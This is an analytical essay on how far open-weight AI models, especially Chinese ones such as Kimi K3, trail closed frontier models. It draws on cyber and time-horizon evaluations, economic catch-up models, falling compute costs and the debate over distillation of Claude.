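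All these figures depend on the evaluator's effort, including how many tokens the model is allowed to use. Lyptus measured how long a hacking task a model could complete, in hours of human work. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the bigger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. That is more than the lag between open and closed models.

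When every model gets the same token budget, those that need more tokens for the same work run out sooner. The UK Institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. A criminal group with one target and plenty of rented computing power might get better results from them than the evaluators. The same extra effort would improve the closed models' results too, so it is hard to say how much the lag would shrink.

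Kimi K3 turned out weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The two agencies also used ExploitBench, which is built from 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the best models did on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

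The agencies did not convert these scores into a lag in months. That was sensible because K3's overall hacking score rested on ExploitBench alone, and scores based on a single benchmark are unstable. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. A single figure would also have described K3 poorly. K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, which only four public closed models had done before, but it scored far below them on ExploitBench.

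### The record since 2023

The case for relying on a lag begins with the claim that the lag holds steady. Epoch AI's October 2025 measurement covers the longest period. For each level of ability that open models had reached since January 2023, Epoch worked out how much earlier closed models had reached it. The average was three and a half months, which Epoch rounds down to three in its headline, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was seven points. Epoch found a lag of four months for early 2026, but that is inside the interval and Epoch had changed its method in between, so the two numbers are poor evidence that followers have fallen further behind.

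Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to average the lag over the whole period. They divide the period into eras of early scaling, reasoning (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) and agents. Each era began with a new kind of closed model that stayed well ahead of open models until other laboratories worked out how to build it. Each also had its own benchmarks, because the old ones had become too easy. Open models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the first ChatGPT of November 2022, until July 2024. They took 8.5 months to catch OpenAI's first reasoning model, and between 4.8 and six months to catch the first strong agents.

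Cloutier and colleagues say that the lag halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is not a halving. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, although they prefer Fable for their daily work.

The middle era also looks quite different on *WeirdML*, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks meant to require careful thought. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), written by WeirdML's makers, found that no open model had caught up on these tasks eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues count a DeepSeek model released eight months after OpenAI's as having caught up, and on Raschka's index DeepSeek had caught up after four months.

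| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 | about 14 months | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | about 1 month | Epoch AI |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
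| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), at building exploits | GLM-5.3 | about 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |

The measured lags range from one month to fourteen, and they do not shrink steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, matched the best closed model of the time, but o1-preview reopened the gap two months later. Whether Llama had caught up at all depends on the test. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, and on WeirdML it had only just reached the level of GPT-4, which was more than a year old.

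Broader measurements disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The UK Institute found that the lag in hacking shortened between 2025 and mid-2026. In the forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks was nearly flat. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, so the best Chinese models had hardly improved for some months. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 the following summer show the gap narrowing. Overall, the evidence suggests that the lag has been roughly steady on average since 2023, at three to six months on public tests and rather more on private ones.

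A steady average is less useful to someone worried about one particular ability, for whom the individual times in the table matter more. The UK Institute warned in July that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, which was among the largest it had seen. At that point the best open-weight model it had tested was about level with closed models from before the jump. By the end of September, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 could do the exploit-building that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. It is unclear which date to count from because, according to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it.

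## What a lag of a few months is worth

Most of the measured lags fall between three and eight months. What such a lag costs the follower depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose that a measured ability doubles every *d* months (the *doubling time*) and that the follower trails by *L* months. The follower is then where the leader was *L* months ago, and since then the leader has doubled its score L/d times. So:

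leader's score / follower's score = 2^(L/d)

If a rival lags by one doubling time, the leader's score is twice as high, whether the doubling takes four months or four years. The score is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The table shows the effect of a four-month lag at three speeds of progress. The leader starts at 12 hours, the figure Cotra gave for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic released that model in February.

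| Doubling time | Leader / follower | Leader now | Follower now | Difference now | Difference a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 12 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 2 | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 48 hours |
| 2 months | 4 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours | 576 hours |

Within each row, both models improve by the same factor over the year, so the ratio between them stays constant and the difference in hours grows by that factor. In the last row, the difference grows from about a day's work to 14 weeks of work, although the rival remains four months behind all year.

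Halving the doubling time has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the lag.

### METR's doubling times

The length of task in the table is what METR calls a model's *time horizon*. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and typically pays about four people to attempt each one. The average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean) is the length of the task, though for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success *p* to the task's length *t*:

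log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. A long horizon means that the model can do hard tasks, not that it works for that long, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days, or 6.4 months, for the whole period. Its estimate for the period since 2023 is shorter, at 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, according to Wikiwand, a mirror of Wikipedia. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed the faster growth, with doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a leader four months ahead has 1.9 times the follower's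 horizon.

The two-month row may be close to the current pace. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If horizons sped up by the same factor, which is a guess, the doubling time would now be a little over two months, and a four-month lag would mean a 3.6-fold difference in horizon, with a range from 2.3 to 6.9. These estimates cover only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

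The formula is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed the tasks and for uncertain completion times. A systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that stretches all the horizons equally cancels out of the ratio, and a 10% error in the doubling time changes the factor of 1.9 only to 1.8 or 2.0. However, if the people who did METR's long tasks were more skilled than those who did the short ones, the doubling time would be wrong, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

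A single release can be far off the trend. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. That is 2.4 times as long, while the formula predicts 1.5 times. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long and the best models can do most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

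Direct measurements of open-weight models are scarce. METR tested several in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and, in November, Kimi K2 Thinking, but every model it added between then and May 2026 was closed. METR has limited staff time and favours models that are relevant to the risks of autonomous AI. To test an open-weight model, it also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private test tasks.

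Estimates for the newer followers are therefore indirect, but they come out about the same. Mozilla's fit puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, which can do tasks 1.74 times as long. That implies that task length doubles every five and a half months. For hacking, Lyptus Research found that both the lag and the doubling time were 5.7 months, so the leader can do tasks twice as long.

### What a factor of two buys

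Halving a model's horizon does not halve its usefulness. In METR's original data, a model's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to convert horizons into success rates. A fivefold increase in horizon, or 2.3 doublings, raises the odds of success on a given task from 1:1 to 4:1, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. On a task that the leader completes half the time, a follower with half the horizon therefore succeeds about 36% of the time.

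A follower can also retry failed tasks, but this helps less than success rates suggest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks in that last group.

The next table compares a leader and a follower over two years, assuming that the lag and the doubling time are both four months and that the curve keeps its shape. The last two columns show how often each completes a four-hour task.

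| Month | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader, four-hour task | Follower, four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 50% | 36% |
| 8 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 77% | 64% |
| 16 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 92% | 86% |
| 24 | 256 hours | 128 hours | 97% | 95% |

The difference in horizons grows from two hours to 128. The difference in scores on the four-hour task shrinks from 14 percentage points to two, because no model can score above 100%. Both columns describe the same two models with the same lag. Someone who wants a six-week project done would pay a lot for the leader's model, but someone with an afternoon's work would hardly notice the difference. This is why abilities with a threshold need separate treatment.

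Being a few months behind does not hurt a follower on jobs that even the best model cannot do, at least until some model can. For example, in its November update METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length, and estimated the relation from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and follows a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with a 20-minute horizon may be only slightly more capable than one with a 10-minute horizon.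 The best followers are probably well past that range by now, but the small models that people can run at home may not be.

### Economists' versions

The formula is sixty years old in economics. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, distinguished the best technology that anyone knows of, *T*, from the technology in actual use, *A*. In their first model practice trails theory by a fixed time *w*, which is shorter where people have more education. (Farmers with more schooling, for example, take up new methods sooner.) If *T* grows at a constant rate λ, then:

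T / A = e^(λw)

This is the same formula as before, with λ = ln 2 / d. Nelson and Phelps concluded that education pays best where technology advances quickly, because a shorter delay is worth more there.

They were not satisfied with a delay that stays the same however much there is to gain by catching up. In their second model, users close a constant share Φ of the remaining distance in each period:

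dA/dt = Φ(T − A)

The ratio T/A then settles at 1 + λ/Φ. Suppose Φ has a value that leaves the follower four months behind, at half the leader's level, when the doubling time is four months. If the doubling time falls to two months, the ratio rises from two to four in the first model, but only to three in the second, where the lag shrinks to 3.2 months.

We can't distinguish between the two models using the AI record. The second model predicts that the lag shortens by about half a month when the doubling time falls from seven months to 4.3 months, and the measured lags vary by far more than that.

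In Paul Krugman's *A "Technology Gap" Model of International Trade* (1986), a lagging country is behind by the same length of time in every industry, but industries progress at different speeds. The delay puts it at the greatest disadvantage in the industries that progress fastest, so it does relatively best in goods whose methods change slowly, and exports those.

AI is improving faster at some kinds of work than at others. Epoch AI found that recent progress has sped up on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam calculates that time horizons in their real work, at 80% success, are shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend by factors of 33 and 41.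 OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations implied.

Naam's factors may be too large, though their direction is plausible. They compare real work with an extrapolation rather than with measured horizons, and employees probably hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. If ability in messy office work doubles once a year, a four-month lag there amounts to a factor of 1.26, compared with 1.9 in the kind of programming that METR tests. A restricted actor's lag would then matter least in the work that is hardest to check.

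### A fixed budget is a different handicap

Some followers are behind because they spend less, and their lag grows over time. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with a frontier developer that triples its spending every year. By their figures, better chips give both developers 1.36 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better training methods add a further factor of 2.8. The fixed-budget developer's *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better methods) therefore grows 3.8-fold a year, while the frontier developer's grows 11.4-fold.

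On these figures, the fixed-budget developer advances at 55% of the frontier's speed, so it falls about 5.4 months further behind each year. After four years it is almost 22 months behind. With task horizons doubling every seven months, the frontier model can then handle tasks 8.5 times as long as the developer's model can. For a follower with a constant four-month lag, the ratio would still be 1.5.

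Fogelson and colleagues ask on which measures the two developers end up level anyway. Let P(C) be the score that a model reaches with effective compute C, and let a and b be the yearly growth factors of the slower and the faster developer. The developers converge on that measure if, for every b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

They call such measures "meek", after the meek who inherit the earth, and all others "mighty". Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers eventually get as close to the ceiling as one likes. A measure without a ceiling is meek, given some smoothness, only if

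P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth in compute. One logarithm turns bᵗ and aᵗ into t log b and t log a, which still move apart, but their ratio approaches a constant. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. A score that grows exactly like log log C therefore leaves a permanent gap of fixed size, and the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly. Squaring the compute raises log log C by only 0.69, and hardly anything people measure grows that slowly.

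Accuracy on a fixed benchmark is their example of a measure that converges, and the time horizon is their example of one that does not. They use a simple model to connect the two. Suppose that a task consists of *n* steps and that a model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently. The longest task that it completes with probability *q* has

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1%, a model gets through about 69 steps half the time. At 0.5% it gets through 138. Its accuracy on a single step has only gone from 99% to 99.5%, and there is little room left above that, but the length of task can go on doubling for as long as the error rate goes on halving.

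The right scale depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers who work with AI. One has to check the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to give the AI longer and longer jobs, and will always prefer a frontier model.

Contests are harder to classify. A smartphone can now beat any human chess champion, so beating people no longer requires the best program, but a stronger program still beats the smartphone. When the prize goes to whoever is ahead, even a tiny lead can decide the outcome.

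The two handicaps have different effects on the same scales:

| Measure | Follower a fixed time behind | Developer on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on fixed tasks | Gap shrinks to nothing | Gap shrinks to nothing, more slowly |
| Index that the frontier raises by a steady number of points a year | Gap stays the same | Gap grows |
| Length of task | Ratio stays the same, difference grows | Ratio and difference both grow |

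The gap can take a long time to shrink to nothing. With the constants that Fogelson and colleagues publish, the gap on four-hour tasks grows until about the start of 2028, when it reaches 47 percentage points, and doesn't fall below three points until around 2035. They call their curves stylised, and the dates are probably too late because the curves assume that AI models' time horizon doubles every seven months. On that trend, the best horizon would have been about three hours in February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours.

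Few of these followers have a fixed budget. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, the previous largest Chinese open-weight model, so the Chinese laboratories are scaling up too. A gang that downloads its models has no training budget at all, and it lags as far behind as the models' publisher does. The assumption of a fixed budget fits a university or a small company that trains its own models, and perhaps a state that export controls have cut off from more chips. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls can preserve a lasting gap with such a state on measures without a ceiling, but can only delay its catching up on measures with one.

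### Looking forward

All of the lags so far measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if the follower improves as fast as the leader did over the same range, and the forward-looking lag is longer if the follower improves more slowly. Suppose the leader's ability is twice the follower's and doubles every two months, while the follower's doubles every four. The leader was at the follower's level two months ago, but the follower will need four months to reach the leader's.

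scaling01 estimated both lags for Chinese models in July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend lines put them 6.1 months behind, looking backward. They also predicted that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, at about 161 points, on 7 March 2027, which is 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Part of that difference is in the counting. By July three of the 11 months had already passed, so the remaining wait was under eight months, still longer than the backward lag.

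The rest comes from the companies' different rates of progress. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, so a ten-point lead is 4.8 months of Anthropic's progress and 8.7 months of Moonshot's. A sudden leap by the leader has a similar effect. Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's backward lag, because K3 was far below it and scaling01 dated K3 by the older models around it. But Mythos Preview added months to the time K3's successors would need to catch up.

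This forward-looking lag is a forecast, though, and it may already be wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, seven weeks before scaling01's central date for Moonshot and four months before the date for Chinese models as a whole. On the index that Raschka used, it scored above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 places one point below Mythos Preview. Kimi models do better on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on Epoch's, so K3.1 Pro may still score below 161 on Epoch's.

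The difference in speed affects when Moonshot might be able to find the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. A lag of 93 days gave 8 March 2027. If Moonshot improves as slowly relative to Anthropic as scaling01's lines suggest, the lag grows to 168 days and the date moves to late May. Leaving Mythos Preview out of Anthropic's line lowers Anthropic's speed to 18.1 points a year and moves the date to early April. All of these dates are probably too early, because they are based on public models and unreleased ones found the weaknesses.

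## How followers close the distance

Moonshot has far less computing power than Anthropic, yet its models are only a few months behind Anthropic's best public model. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute manage to compete. They can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho asks whether any of these helps companies with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. Followers also benefit as computing gets cheaper, and they can keep improving a model they already have.

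### Falling cost

Training a model to a fixed standard costs less every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of computing operations, b = f_h(i), and training turns those operations into a model with performance p = f_a(b). Together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The price performance of hardware, f_h, and the efficiency of training methods, f_a, both improve over time. Reaching a given level of performance therefore takes less money, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given amount of money also buys more performance for every developer, including the richest, which they call the *performance effect*.

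Their example is a program that sorts the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The hardware and methods trends they cite explain nearly all of the drop. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing required every nine months. Over four years, chips would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and methods by a factor of about 40. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 160, from $1,000 to about $6.

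The access effect brings followers to the leader's old level while the performance effect takes the leader to a new one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to reach new abilities first, dangerous ones included, and everyone else to reach them later. How much later depends on the difference in budgets. If the leader spends *k* times as much as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

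t = ln k / ln g

years. On the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer with a constant budget gets 3.8 times as much effective compute each year. With a tenth of the leader's budget, it would need 1.7 years, or 21 months. If it also tripled its spending every year, as they assume the frontier does, *g* would be 11.4 and the wait would be 11 months. Most of the measured lags are between three and eight months, so followers are probably getting help from something besides falling cost.

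Someone who downloads a model skips the cost of training and pays only to run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. One of them, EXAONE 4.0 32B, released by LG's research arm in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 seven months before. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

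That is still Epoch's latest measurement for home hardware, and the lag may have grown since. Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that the same gaming card will run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so this would put home computers about two years behind the frontier. A forecast from one conference talk is weak evidence, but a growing lag makes sense because the best open-weight models have grown to trillions of parameters while the card's memory has not changed.

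Renting is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the price per token for a model of equal ability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A group without hardware benefits from this as much as a company does, if someone will rent to it.

### Inventing and reproducing methods

Ho doubts that poor companies can out-invent rich ones. A shortage of chips does push researchers to economise, and DeepSeek has developed several methods that save computing power. But testing whether an idea still works in large models takes a lot of computing power, and the leading laboratories use most of theirs for experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer early-career researchers about twice the pay that DeepSeek does, even after allowing for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the scaling laws that relate a model's size to its performance, and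 the reasoning model.

Kimi K3 suggests that Moonshot has kept pace with the field's improvement in methods, which is an achievement for a company short of chips but would not close a gap. Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at the Allen Institute for AI, considers Chinese laboratories far more efficient with money than American ones. In the newsletter Interconnects, he cites Moonshot's statement that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Fogelson and colleagues put the improvement in methods across the whole field at a factor of 2.8 a year, slightly more than Moonshot's gain.

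Reproducing somebody else's method, which economists call a *spillover*, is easier than inventing one. Researchers change jobs, talk to one another, and work backwards from what companies publish. Ho gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the o1 figure is partly guesswork.

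Knowing that something can be done helps followers. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others are willing to put effort into the same idea. The first laboratory also pays for the failed attempts. Lambert similarly says that Chinese companies concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper than trying to push the frontier in big steps, as American companies do.

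Ho sees several limits to this. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. Ho supposes that this takes three months, during which the leader moves on. If a method needs a new model, the lag is at least as long as a training run. In practice, nobody understands the method on the first day. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently have a lot left to work out for themselves.

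Methods also travel from followers to leaders. Anyone at Anthropic can read what DeepSeek publishes, and followers who release their weights give away more than leaders who do not. Fortune (2026) reported that the American start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines, also American, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. According to Lambert, K3's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones, resembles a design that researchers introduced in late 2024. Alibaba and Nvidia have moved to related designs. It took about a year and a half to get from the first papers to a model as large as K3.

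Spillovers therefore shorten the lag after a big change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, but give followers little permanent advantage. Ho does not think they are enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) many prompts on the skill it wants and trains its own model (the student) to give similar answers. Answers that include reasoning are more useful than bare results. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek therefore prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades to train the student by trial and error. It may also ask the teacher to write tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on.

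The student model keeps its size and what it had already learned, and it gains some of the teacher's skill in the areas the prompts covered. Anthropic says that Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude were about coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, and vision, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Copying a model does not take much data. Ho estimates that about four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, so each would average about 7,700 tokens. If the other two companies' exchanges were as long, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens, several times what Ho thinks is enough. DeepSeek would have collected a little over one billion, too little to copy a whole range of reasoning skills this way. But using a teacher model to grade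 answers takes far less text.

DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in various sizes, and published the results. Ho uses these results to show how much of R1's ability survives distillation. *Active parameters* are the ones a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA is the science test mentioned earlier.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
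|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student uses a fifth as many parameters per token as R1. It scores less than five percentage points below R1 on MATH, where scores are high anyway, but more than 22 points below it on GPQA. The smallest student does little better on GPQA than guessing among the four options. Distilling a model into a smaller one seems to preserve technique better than knowledge, presumably because a small model has less room for facts.

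Distillation seems to save enormous amounts of training compute on some tests. Without a teacher model, reaching the same MATH score would take roughly hundreds of times the pretraining compute (Ho says multiple orders of magnitude), while on GPQA the saving is several-fold. Ho distrusts the larger number and looks for evidence across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to its smaller relative GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Neither comparison measures compute directly. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

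A narrowing of that size would shorten the lag considerably. If distillation cut the compute a follower needs to a third, to take an illustrative figure, the handicap would fall from 10 to 3.3. For a follower that triples its spending every year, the same formula as before then gives a wait of about six months instead of 11, which is within the range that evaluators have measured. This is consistent with distillation making up the difference but doesn't prove it, since spillovers could have the same effect.

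Ho has other reservations. Developers may tune a distilled model to benchmarks, so it does worse on everything else. OpenAI's small models, for example, often do badly on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves or limit them to chosen customers. Nobody can distil the unreleased models that found the weaknesses in cryptography without first getting access to them.

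Distillation may also be less useful than it was. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that distillation explained much of how open models keep up, but was losing relevance because developers now rely more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it towards whatever scored well. Ho agrees that a follower has to do much of this training itself, which requires practice tasks, software to run them and compute. Lambert expected open models to stay six to nine months behind, but five months later, after K3, put the gap at perhaps three to five months.

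### How much Kimi K3 owed to copying

The February accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax revived what Lichtenberg (2026) described as a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but objects that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service.

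The most detailed reply came in July, after Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build K3 (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Other critics objected that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

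Xian's dates are good evidence that Moonshot did not build K3 out of Fable 5, but they do not rule out a smaller contribution. Fable had also been available for a few days in June, before Anthropic had to switch it off, and a developer can add a teacher model's answers late in training. The dates have no bearing on the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic had reported five months earlier, which were with older models.

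Moonshot's official denial was narrow too. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, said that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot had used some of Claude's answers. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations altogether and called distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

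Lambert thinks that distillation contributed at most a small part of K3's strength, and infers this largely from how good K3 is and from Moonshot's published methods. Lambert favours open models and had visited Moonshot, whereas Dean Ball works for OpenAI and was attacking K3 at the time, so Ball's view may count for more. Li reports that Ball conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Nobody outside Moonshot has seen the training data, but K3 would probably have been a strong model without Claude, though some of its skill at coding and using tools probably did come from Claude.

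### Whether a copier can pass its teacher

If a student model can never be better than the teacher it copies, distillation can shorten a follower's lag but never eliminate it. Every student in the R1 table does worse than R1 on every test. A student that only imitates also learns its teacher's mistakes.

But copiers can choose what to imitate. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of programming task in half its attempts. A copier can ask for four solutions to each task, run them all, and train only on those that work. If the attempts were independent, at least one would work for 94% of the tasks, so the student would learn from better answers than the teacher's average one. This only works for tasks that a computer can check, and it doesn't help with tasks that the teacher always fails, which made up about a third of METR's tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability. To learn those, a copier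 has to use several teachers with different strengths or let the student learn by trial and error. Lambert, too, says that students can outperform their teachers.

The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable supports the same conclusion. Moonshot's K3 beat Fable 5 in Arena's website tests, so if the accusation is true, the copy outperformed the original in at least one area.

The next Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, passed more of the leading models. When it appeared on 23 October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. On this index, Kimi's developer, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, had overtaken Claude Fable 5.1 less than two months after that model's release.

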